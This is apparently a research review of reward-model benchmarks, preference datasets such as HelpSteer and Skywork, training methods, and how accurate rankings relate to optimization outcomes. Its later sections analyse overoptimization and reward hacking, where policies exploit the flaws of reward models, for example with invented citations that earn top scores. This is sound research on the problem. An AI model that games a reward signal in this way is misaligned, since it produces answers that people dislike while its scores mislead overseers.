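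RMB also includes lists in which a model must rank one answer above at least two worse ones. Scores on these lists were about 17 points lower on average than on pairs. Generative judges' scores fell more than scalar models' did, especially on harmlessness.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a reward model can hardly be good at both helpfulness and harmlessness, because the two rankings of the top ten models had a correlation of −0.57. Selecting the top ten could produce this result by itself, because a model with a middling score on one quality needs a high score on the other to be included. Across all 19 models in the paper's results, the Spearman correlation between pairwise accuracy on helpfulness and on harmlessness is about +0.69, so models that are better at one are generally better at the other.

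Results on the individual scenarios further support the idea that harmlessness is hard to judge. The top models scored fairly consistently across the helpfulness tasks, but on sexual topics some scored above 70% while others fell below chance. All of them were weak on privacy and intellectual property.

### One right answer among four

By 2025 the best reward models scored close to the maximum on RewardBench. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unpublished requests from real users. Earlier benchmarks had mostly taken their prompts from public tests, which developers might have used in training. The team compared the new prompts with 20 common tests and found no overlap.

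Five of the six domains set one right answer against three wrong ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers | Who or what checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain errors, such as a "bat-smacking bonus" in Test cricket | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with spot checks by people |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule, such as ending every sentence with an emoji | A program, then a person |
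| Maths | 183 | They reach the wrong result | A majority vote among models' answers, then a person |
| Safety | 450 | Most comply where they should refuse, or the reverse | GPT-4o with written rules, then a person |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a different question | People checked the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other answers are right | A person |

Some checks are more reliable than others. A program can verify that every sentence ends with an emoji, but the factuality labels rely on agreement between two language models, GPT-4o and Claude. The team discarded about 30% of the items because the models disagreed. This removes doubtful labels, but probably also the hardest questions, and it keeps any error that both models make.

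Some of the factual errors appeared in chatbots' ordinary answers, and others were subtle mistakes that the researchers told a chatbot to insert. Reward models were worse at spotting the ordinary errors. Deliberate mistakes may leave traces in the writing, so a benchmark that relied on them would overstate how well a reward model catches the errors that occur in practice.

For the precise instructions, all four answers to a prompt come from the same chatbot. Otherwise the test might compare a poor answer that obeys the rule with an excellent one that breaks it, and people could reasonably disagree about which is better. The researchers also dropped rules that tended to ruin the answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

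The Ties domain contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer. Suppose it gives red 3.0, green 2.6 and violet 1.9, and gives the wrong answer pink 1.5. The model passes the first part of the test because every right answer scores above pink. It fails the second part because the gap between red and violet (1.1) is larger than the gap between violet and pink (0.4). In reinforcement learning, these scores would push a policy towards always answering "red".

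The overall score is the plain average of the six domains. These were some of the leading results in the paper:

| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (generative) | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
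| Gemini 2.5 Pro (generative) | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (generative) | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

An 8-billion-parameter scalar model came first, ahead of general chatbots that are far more capable at most other tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at maths, where it helps to work out the answer before grading it. The top model's two-point lead over LMUnit is not conclusive, since its score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The error is that large mainly because the smallest domains count as much as the largest.

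Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, and RewardBench 2 presents this as a sign of greater difficulty. Much of the drop could come from the change of format. If errors are independent, a model that prefers the right answer to a single wrong one 93% of the time will prefer it to all three wrong ones only 80% of the time. The low scores on precise instructions are better evidence of difficulty, since one model gets 98.4 on Focus and 66.3 on precise instructions in the same format.

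### Signs of overfitting to the first version

Developers could see their position on RewardBench's public leaderboard and adjust their models to climb it, even without training on the test pairs. If someone trains 50 models and releases the one with the best score, they are selecting for whatever suits those 2,985 pairs, including quirks of format such as the reference solutions in the maths pairs.

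Malik and colleagues compared other developers' models with about 120 that they had trained themselves and had not tuned for either version of the benchmark. Scores on the two versions were less closely correlated for the other developers' models, as one would expect if some of those models owed part of their score on the first version to choices that don't carry over to new prompts.

Other explanations are possible. The outside models differ more in size, design and training data, so they have more ways to do well on one test and badly on the other. The leading outside models also scored close together near the top of the first version, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation. Malik's team had trained some deliberately bad models on reversed labels, which would raise the correlation among the team's own models if the comparison included them. The paper describes only a potential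 problem.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

Disagreement between annotators limits how accurate a reward model can be on ordinary preference data. Checking answers for correctness removes that limit, so a model could in principle get every pair right, and someone can inspect each failure to find out what went wrong. It also makes it possible to test cases where people judge unreliably. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often rewarded invented links, and a reward model that learned to do the same would look accurate on a held-out split of their data but fail a good factuality test.

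Benchmarks like RewardBench 2 can only include differences that someone can check. Length, detail and format, the most common causes of disagreement between annotators, are left out or appear only as distractions. Most choices between two competent answers involve no error, so a model could score perfectly on RewardBench 2 and still be poor at telling which of two accurate explanations a beginner would find clearer.

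Some answers are also marked correct because of a policy on what models should refuse. One safety prompt in RewardBench 2 asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the answer marked correct is a refusal, because of the risk of infection. Many users would prefer instructions with advice on hygiene. Malik and colleagues left out several categories in which they expected such disputes, but a program cannot determine the right answer to this prompt.

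Their results allow a rough test of whether correctness can stand in for preference. They scored 17 of their reward models on RewardBench 2 and on a set of people's choices in Chatbot Arena. The correlation was 0.89 across all 17, but it falls to about 0.46 without the three deliberately bad models, which did badly on both tests. Removing the same three models lowers the correlation between the two versions of RewardBench from 0.97 to 0.90.

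The estimate of 0.46 is imprecise because it comes from 14 models, and all of them agreed with people's choices between 59.5% and 63.5% of the time, which leaves little variation to predict. Even so, the result means that a RewardBench 2 score can identify a broken reward model but is little help in judging which of two decent ones better matches people's choices.

Correctness and human preference conflict most sharply on the hard pairs in *RM-Bench*. Suppose most readers miss a subtle error and pick the well-formatted wrong answer. A reward model that accurately predicts their choices will then fail the test. Developers who want a truthful chatbot should prefer a model that passes, but its score would measure how well it corrects human judgements rather than how closely it matches them.

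## Newer open datasets and the models trained on them, 2023 to 2026

Most of the leading models on RewardBench learned from newer data than HH and SHP. Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA measured what such a change is worth. Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *HelpSteer2*, trained the same network, Llama 3 70B, on four open datasets in turn. Two of them were NVIDIA's own, HelpSteer and its successor HelpSteer2, and volunteers had written Open Assistant. These are the accuracies on RewardBench:

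| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 | 73.9 | 68.8 |
| Open Assistant | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 79.1 | 66.7 |
| HelpSteer | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 66.1 | 67.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 66.5 |

HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs, less than a tenth as many as HH. The model trained on HH was slightly better than the one trained on HelpSteer2 on ordinary chat and on the older test sets, which include HH's own helpfulness pairs. It was far worse on pairs where the worse answer also reads well or contains a mistake in maths or code.

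Part of HelpSteer2's lead comes from tuning. Its model rates five qualities, and the team searched for the weighting that gave the best RewardBench score. For a larger model, using the helpfulness rating alone lowered the score by only one point, so tuning can't explain a 15-point gap.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attribute HH's weaknesses to its weak chatbots, simple prompts and light checks on crowdworkers. They class SHP separately, as data for a single domain, online forums.

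### UltraFeedback and its licence problem

UltraFeedback, released in October 2023, used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to grade answers. Developers can turn the grades into preference pairs. This method is cheap and avoids careless crowdworkers, but OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, so a company that trained a commercial chatbot with UltraFeedback took a legal risk that academics did not.

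NVIDIA took steps to avoid this. Most HelpSteer2 prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. NVIDIA kept the users' messages, deleted ChatGPT's replies and generated new ones with one of its own models. For HelpSteer3, it signed a contract with the company Mistral before publishing answers from two of Mistral's models. Both datasets have a licence that allows commercial use.

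The HelpSteer3 paper also argues that GPT-4's accuracy as a judge, 86.0% on RewardBench, limits the quality of any dataset it labels. The limit isn't strict, since ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on data that GPT-4 helped to produce, scored 90.8% in the HelpSteer2 results. Training can average out random errors in GPT-4's labels, but it doesn't remove consistent biases.

GPT-4's preferences may also have affected RewardBench results. People labelled some of the benchmark's Chat Hard pairs, and GPT-4 labelled others. NVIDIA's best model of October 2024 came within 2.2 points of a leading rival, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on each human-labelled subset, but trailed it by 11 to 19 points on the subsets GPT-4 labelled. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Skywork model had learned GPT-4's preferences, because GPT-4 had judged some of its training data.

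### Paid annotators and heavy filtering

About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the answers in HelpSteer2 from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped the prompt if those still differed by more than two points. In all, the labelling company and the researchers discarded about half of the annotations.

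The annotators also compared the two answers directly, and NVIDIA later published these comparisons as HelpSteer2-Preference. Annotators could prefer either answer at one of three levels, from "slightly better" to "much better", or reject both, but they could not declare a tie. Each annotator also wrote down a reason.

Each pair's label is the rounded average of the three closest annotator choices, on a scale from −3 to 3. If four annotators choose −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the team excluded pairs like this because the annotators disagreed too widely. The team also left out of training any pair whose average rounds to 0, such as one with choices of −1, −1 and 1, which removed another 22%. The final dataset has 7,118 pairs.

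The annotators who remain after this filtering agree strongly, as expected, because the procedure removes dissenters. It also leaves few examples of close or divisive choices for training a reward model. Direct comparison did recover some finer distinctions. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time.

HelpSteer3-Preference (March 2025) applied nearly the same method to 40,476 pairs of answers from 17 models, judged by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, code questions went to people who had worked as software engineers, and questions in 13 languages other than English went to fluent speakers. Annotators could search the web but not consult a language model.

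Wang, Zeng and their colleagues compared datasets by training Llama 3.3 70B on each one and testing the resulting models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. JudgeBench tests whether a model can identify the correct answer to hard questions on general knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork's 80,000 pairs | 73.6 | 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |
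| HelpSteer3, all parts | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part only | 82.4 | 69.4 |

The paper emphasises the last two rows, each of which has the top scalar score on one benchmark. A developer who used the whole dataset would have scored 1.2 points higher on one benchmark and 0.3 points higher on the other than with HelpSteer2-Preference, which is less than a quarter of the size.

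Models trained on different parts of the dataset evidently learn different preferences. The model trained on the English parts preferred a short correct answer to a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. The multilingual model's rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. A model trained only on the code comparisons scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, close to guessing. The annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, whereas JudgeBench measures only correctness.

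### Ratings against comparisons

HelpSteer2 has ratings and comparisons for the same answers, so Wang, Bukharin and their colleagues could test regression against Bradley-Terry on matched data. They trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct both ways. The regression models learned to predict the ratings. The Bradley-Terry models used three versions of the loss, where Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and m is 1, 2 or 3 depending on how strongly annotators preferred the chosen answer:

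regular: −log σ(Δ)

with margin: −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled: −m log σ(Δ)

Suppose Δ is 0.8 and the annotators thought the chosen answer much better, so m is 3. The regular loss is 0.37. The margin version gives 2.3, because its loss stays high until the scores differ by about three points. The scaled version gives 1.1, as if the pair appeared three times in the data.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
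| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, regular or with margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The best versions of the two methods score 0.3 points apart on RewardBench. The overall score has a standard error of about half a point at this level, so the two are effectively tied. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of method matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded, including the strength of their preferences.

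Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. The team first trained a model to predict helpfulness ratings, then trained it further on the comparisons. They then used extrapolation, moving the model's weights further in the direction that the second step had changed them. The resulting model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, ranking first among more than 140 models on the leaderboard on 1 October 2024. The last 0.4 points came after the team tried nearly 30 settings for how far to move the weights, so that gain is less reliable than the rest of the score.

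The methods still differ in what their scores mean. A regression model's scores stay roughly between 0 and 4, where 4 means a perfectly helpful answer. On RewardBench's answers, the winning model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. Regression is therefore better for filtering training data with a single cutoff, which ordinary Bradley-Terry scores can't support.

### Skywork's 80,000 pairs, then 26 million

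In 2024, the Chinese company Skywork AI instead selected 80,000 pairs from existing datasets, including HelpSteer2, the synthetic set Magpie, OffsetBias, which targets judges' biases, and the safety set WildGuard. The resulting set was so successful that it displaced alternatives. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. They say that progress in open reward models and preference datasets has stagnated since September 2024.

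Models that scored high on RewardBench did not do as well on *RM-Bench*. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on RewardBench, but on *RM-Bench* it ranked 88.9% of the easy pairs correctly and only 42.1% of the hard ones, where the wrong answer is longer or better formatted.

For the second version, the team gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. It began with about a million pairs, of which people checked some and language models labelled the rest. The people followed a strict protocol, with written guidelines for each pair. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final judgements themselves.

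This work took eight rounds. In each, the team trained a reward model on the machine-made labels and tested it on the human-checked ones. For every pair the model got wrong, a program fetched up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. For a pair the model got right with probability p, the program fetched 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at 0.6 and one at 0.9. Language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompt.

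The remaining tens of millions of pairs needed no more human work. To pass one of the main filters, a pair's existing label had to agree with a reward model trained only on human-checked data, and also with either the main reward model or the language models. This kind of filter can entrench errors, because if both reward models are wrong in the same way, it keeps the wrong labels that match their error and discards the correct ones.

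All the models have scalar heads and were trained with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives their average scores over seven benchmarks, with two older models for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork's first version, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM, the best earlier open model | 70 billion | 73.8 |
| Second version, Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
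| Second version, Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| Second version, Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 |
| Second version, Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 72.3 |
| Second version, Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 77.1 |
| Second version, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 |

The new data raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by almost 17 points. Data from many public sources may overlap with benchmarks built from public prompts, which would inflate the averages. Overlap can't easily explain the whole gain, because the Llama model also rose from about 72% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2, where most of the prompts were unpublished.

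### Quantity or curation

Liu and colleagues separated the effects of data quantity and curation using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs with their original labels did not improve the starting model, but performance kept rising as they added curated pairs. About 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the total, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

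A smaller experiment on the first round alone compared curation by language models and by people. Filtering by language models added 0.1 points, and filtering by people added 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples recovered 0.9 points.

They then varied what the human annotators had to work with, starting from a reward model that averaged 71.0.

| What annotators had | Average | Gain |
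|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also machine-written guidelines for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each group of annotations covered a different set of pairs, and models trained on those sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from unaided human judgement is therefore within the noise. Most of the benefit came from guidance and checking, which is consistent with HH, whose crowdworkers seldom checked facts. But several of the benchmarks have correct answers, so scores on them depend more on fact-checking than on a good sense of what readers like.

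The team also reversed the labels on the 14 million pairs it had discarded and added them back, and the average rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the discarded labels were presumably wrong by the benchmarks' standards, though nobody checked them by hand.

### Base models and second passes

Skywork's results come from one training recipe, but for RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained models with different data, base models and training settings. They used Skywork's 80,000 pairs and the preference data behind Tulu 3, an open chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI. Skywork's data helped most with safety and with spotting off-topic answers, while Tulu's data helped most with factual accuracy. For every base model, training on both datasets gave a higher average score than training on either alone.

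For maths, the base model mattered more than the data. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct outperformed ones ten times their size built on Llama and Tulu. Reward models also seem to inherit skills that their base model acquired when it was trained as a chatbot. Those built on Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had different strengths, even though both base models come from the same pretrained Llama network.

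Developers usually train reward models for only one pass through the data, for fear of overfitting. In eight of 18 combinations of base model and dataset, the best reward model had trained for two passes. That is about the share to expect if the second pass made no difference and the team had tried both options equally often. The result is good evidence that a second pass is often harmless, but weaker evidence that it helps.

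### Scalar heads and written verdicts

A scalar model must score an answer immediately after reading it, while a generative judge can first work through the problem in writing, which should help it find mistakes.

The first attempt to teach models to reason before judging by using human explanations lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues used the annotators' explanations in HelpSteer2-Preference to train a model to write an explanation before naming the better answer. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for the same network trained to name the better answer without an explanation, and 91.5% or more for the scalar versions. This suggests that explanations annotators write after deciding are a poor way to teach a model how to decide. However, the dataset had fewer than 7,000 examples, in free-form prose, so the result may not hold for larger or more structured datasets.

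Reinforcement learning worked better. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's team rewarded a judge for reaching the right verdict and let it find its own way of reasoning. This failed with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and succeeded with a 49-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason before answering. Trained on the whole of HelpSteer3, the two kinds of model compare as follows on *RM-Bench*:

| | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Overall |
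|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, 70 billion | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 71.9 | 78.5 |
| Generative, 49 billion | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 71.2 | 82.7 |

The advantage is entirely in maths and code. Writing made no difference to chat or safety, and it did not make the model better at rejecting well-formatted wrong answers. Because the base models differ, some of the gain in maths may come from the 49-billion-parameter model's earlier training.

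A written verdict took more than 100 times as much computation as a score. Averaging 32 verdicts raised the overall result to 84.0%, but took 32 times as much computation as a single verdict. Wang and colleagues consider this impractical for reinforcement learning, which needs scores for huge numbers of answers, but useful for small evaluations.

### Writing only when unsure

Many comparisons are easy, so generating a written verdict for each one wastes computation. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a judge on Qwen3-14B that reads two answers and immediately outputs A or B. Its confidence is the absolute value of the log-odds between the two letters. If this is at least 5, the verdict is final. Otherwise the model writes a short reflection and decides again.

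A threshold of 5 corresponds to odds of 148 to 1, so the model reflects unless its confidence is above 99.3%.

The team trained on each pair twice, once with A imposed as the first verdict and once with B, to stop the reflection from just repeating the first verdict. The reward depended only on the final choice.

| Version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reflects | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
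| Reflects when unsure | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| Always reflects | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

Selective reflection achieved about 70% of the possible gain. The imposed verdicts seem to have contributed little, since a version trained without them averaged 82.7 when it always reflected.

Zhu and colleagues call 82.9 the best result to date, but their comparison leaves out Skywork's second version. Its 8-billion-parameter Llama model averages 89.7 on the same three benchmarks without generating any text. Skywork had far more training data, so its higher score isn't evidence against selective reflection. A scalar model could use selective reflection too, by passing response pairs with similar scores to a slower judge.

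### A distribution instead of a number

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* keeps the low cost of a single pass but changes what comes out of it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has no scalar head. The model reads an answer, and its probabilities for the next token being each digit from 1 to 9 become a distribution over grades. Training maximises the probability that a grade drawn for the chosen answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer:

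P(chosen beats rejected) = Σₛ p_chosen(s) × P(rejected grade < s)

The score is the average grade. An answer that is equally likely to deserve a 5 or a 9 scores 7, the same as one that certainly deserves a 7, but the two have different distributions. Using the most likely grade instead would lower accuracy by 9 to 17 points, largely because of ties.

Replacing this training objective with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered its scores by between 1.1 and 2.1 points across the benchmarks. The gain from the objective is therefore modest, and other changes to the loss have not always helped. Liu and colleagues found that, among the models built on Gemma 2 27B, Skywork's original had a higher average score than every variant with a modified loss.

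An extra step uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie the grades to absolute quality, pushing good answers towards 7 to 9 and bad ones towards 1 to 3. It cut the calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%, compared with 26.7% for the untrained base model. The paper gives no such figure for a Bradley-Terry model, so the improvement over an ordinary scalar head is unknown.

### The case against a single learned score

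Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, object to scalar reward models in general. They argue that a scalar model reduces many qualities to one number without showing how it weighed them. A policy can then exploit whatever shortcuts the model learned, and developers who notice a problem can't correct the model without retraining it. Jia, Yang and colleagues want the principles for judging responses written down, where people can read and edit them.

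The system gives an ordinary language model a general guide to judging. For each pair of answers, the model lists how they differ, writes weighted criteria that fit those differences, and compares the answers on each criterion from −2 to 2. A program then takes the weighted average. For example, if accuracy has a weight of 5 and brevity a weight of 3, and the first answer is slightly more accurate (+1) but much too long (−2), the average is (5 − 6)/8, or −0.125. The second answer wins narrowly, and anyone who disagrees can see from the scores that brevity decided the result.

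The judge needs no training, but the team tuned the guide on about 2,000 pairs by editing it automatically and keeping the versions that best matched people's choices. With a 235-billion-parameter judge, this raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 85.4% to 90.7%.

In the fairest comparison with a scalar model, both models use the same base model, Qwen3-8B. The column covers the Chinese conversations in PPE, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues.

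| Model | RewardBench 2 | PPE human choices | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork's second version, Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 76.4 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Open Rubric System, Qwen3-8B | 75.1 | 73.5 | 92.4 | 89.5 | 82.6 |
| Skywork's second version, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 79.6 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| Open Rubric System, 235 billion | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.4 |

The rubric system scores much higher on JudgeBench and RM-Bench, where one answer is correct, but the scalar model with the same base does better at predicting people's actual choices. Jia and colleagues had used language models and human reviewers to mark what they considered obvious errors in those human labels, which could favour a judge whose decisions resemble a language model's. The rubric system did especially badly on the precise instructions in RewardBench 2, scoring 26.9%, and needed a much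 larger judge to overcome this.

The objection about compression applies less to the number than to how the model arrives at it. In reinforcement learning, the rubric system also produces one number per answer, by comparing each answer with a randomly chosen one from the same group. But it also records the reasons. This record helps people find faults if the stated criteria really determined the verdict. Here, a program weighs the criteria in a way that people can inspect.

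### What the cheaper model can still do

Scalar models also do better against other kinds of judge than one might expect. On PPE's Chatbot Arena votes, in English and other languages, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched people's choices 77.3% of the time, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o and 66.3% for J1-Llama-70B, a judge trained to reason. These figures are from 2025, and stronger general models have appeared since.

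On JudgeBench, Liu and colleagues report an average across four subjects of 80.0% for their scalar model and 86.2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest effort setting. The percentages are consistent with a test of 154 knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 maths and 42 coding questions. With those counts, weighting every question equally narrows the gap to 78.6% against 80.9%. The scalar model is better on knowledge, where a long chain of reasoning can't supply a missing fact, and worse on reasoning and coding.

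Size and training data don't always determine whether a scalar or a generative reward model does better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists results for one of each from DeepSeek, both with 27 billion parameters. The scalar model was better at matching human choices (68.3% vs. 64.7%) and at picking verifiably correct answers (66.7% vs. 59.8%). The generative model was better on *RMB* (69.0% vs. 57.9%), where GPT-4 supplied the labels.

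The two kinds of model differ more clearly in how much computation they need than in accuracy. To rank 16 answers, a scalar model reads each one once. The rubric system judges every pair in both orders in its benchmark tests, which would mean 240 written verdicts here. Comparing each answer with a single reference cuts this to 15 pairs, but for each pair the system must still list the differences, write a set of criteria and give a verdict on every criterion.

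## Whether more accurate rankings lead to better answers

In a pairwise test, a reward model ranks two answers that were chosen in advance. In use, its scores determine which answers people see or which ones a policy learns to write. Selecting the highest-scoring answers favours good answers, but also answers that the model overrates. A reward model can therefore rank fixed pairs well and still select poor answers.

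### What selection does to errors

Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains a trick, such as an invented citation, that earns a top score although people dislike it. Such an answer appears in only 0.2% of random pairs, so it hardly affects pairwise accuracy. But if the highest-scoring of 16 answers is chosen (best-of-16), it will contain the trick 1.6% of the time, and with best-of-1,000 this rises to 63%.

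Ordinary noise does less damage. Suppose the score is an answer's true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves. Wen and colleagues use this model to connect accuracy with the share of a rise in score that reflects better quality. They solve the equations numerically, but the result has a simple form:

real share = sin²(180° × (accuracy − ½))

The share of an answer's score advantage that reflects true quality is 10% when the reward model is 60% accurate, 35% at 70%, 65% at 80% and 90% at 90%. At 70% accuracy, for example, an answer that scores one point above average is only 0.35 points better on average. Picking from more candidates still helps, though true quality rises by less than the scores do. If this kind of noise were the only problem, adding candidates would never lower true quality.

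*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that optimizing for a reward model's score can eventually make answers worse. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of quality. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers. With more optimization, the larger model's score rose at first and later dropped, while the smaller model's score kept rising. They call this overoptimization.

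They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which grows as the distribution of answers moves away from what the original policy would write. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing d for its square root, they found that the true score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

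Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to better true scores. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. They looked more alike when compared at equal scores from the smaller reward model, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true score. Adding a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve the true score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

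Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much extra data helps in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They trained scalar reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for human judges, and used them to pick from up to 8,192 answers. The peak true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under their theory, squaring the number of comparisons, say from 600 to 360,000, raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted the data almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The experiments used no human preferences and did not train a policy.

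Frick and colleagues also found overoptimization without a stand-in judge. On a set of coding problems where a program checked the answers, many reward models picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew towards 32.

### Ten reward models, each in turn the judge

Wen and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts the result of optimisation. They needed many reward models of known quality, so they trained ten from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, randomly reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the true judge of the other nine, which gave 90 combinations.

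For each combination, they optimised a policy against the imperfect reward model and measured how much the judge's average score for its answers rose. They divided this by the rise from optimising against the judge directly. If the score rises by 2 points with direct optimisation and by 1.5 with the imperfect model, the result is 75%.

Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this result for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Always choosing the most accurate of the nine reward models would have given an average reciprocal rank of 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.5 for always choosing the model with the second-best result and 0.31 for choosing at random. Accuracy is therefore a useful guide for both methods, and a better one for best-of-n.

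Public reward models are probably harder to compare. These ten differed mainly in random label noise, whereas public models also differ in training data, base model and systematic biases. If all ten models scored long answers too highly, the experiment would not reveal it, because the judge would have the same bias.

The researchers also tried measures based on five answers per prompt. The table gives their Spearman correlations with the result.

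| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five answers | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's tau, five answers | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| NDCG, five answers | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Calibration error predicted almost nothing. Using five answers per prompt instead of two improved the correlation for the ranking measures by only 0.02 or 0.03, which is less than the variation between different random choices of the two answers. Ranking five answers also takes more work. When Wen and colleagues held the number of comparisons fixed, extra answers per prompt helped predict best-of-n results, though the benefit of adding more tapered off quickly when that number was small. For PPO, extra answers made no significant difference.

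The choice of answers mattered at least as much as their number. RewardBench's own pairs predicted best-of-n better than any of the five-answer measures. The researchers also built test pairs from different parts of the judge's ranking. The most informative pairs for best-of-n contrasted a middling answer with a poor one, while the best pairs for PPO contrasted a very good answer with a middling one. PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model soon has to distinguish between answers near the top of the ranking, where Anthropic's reward model was least accurate.

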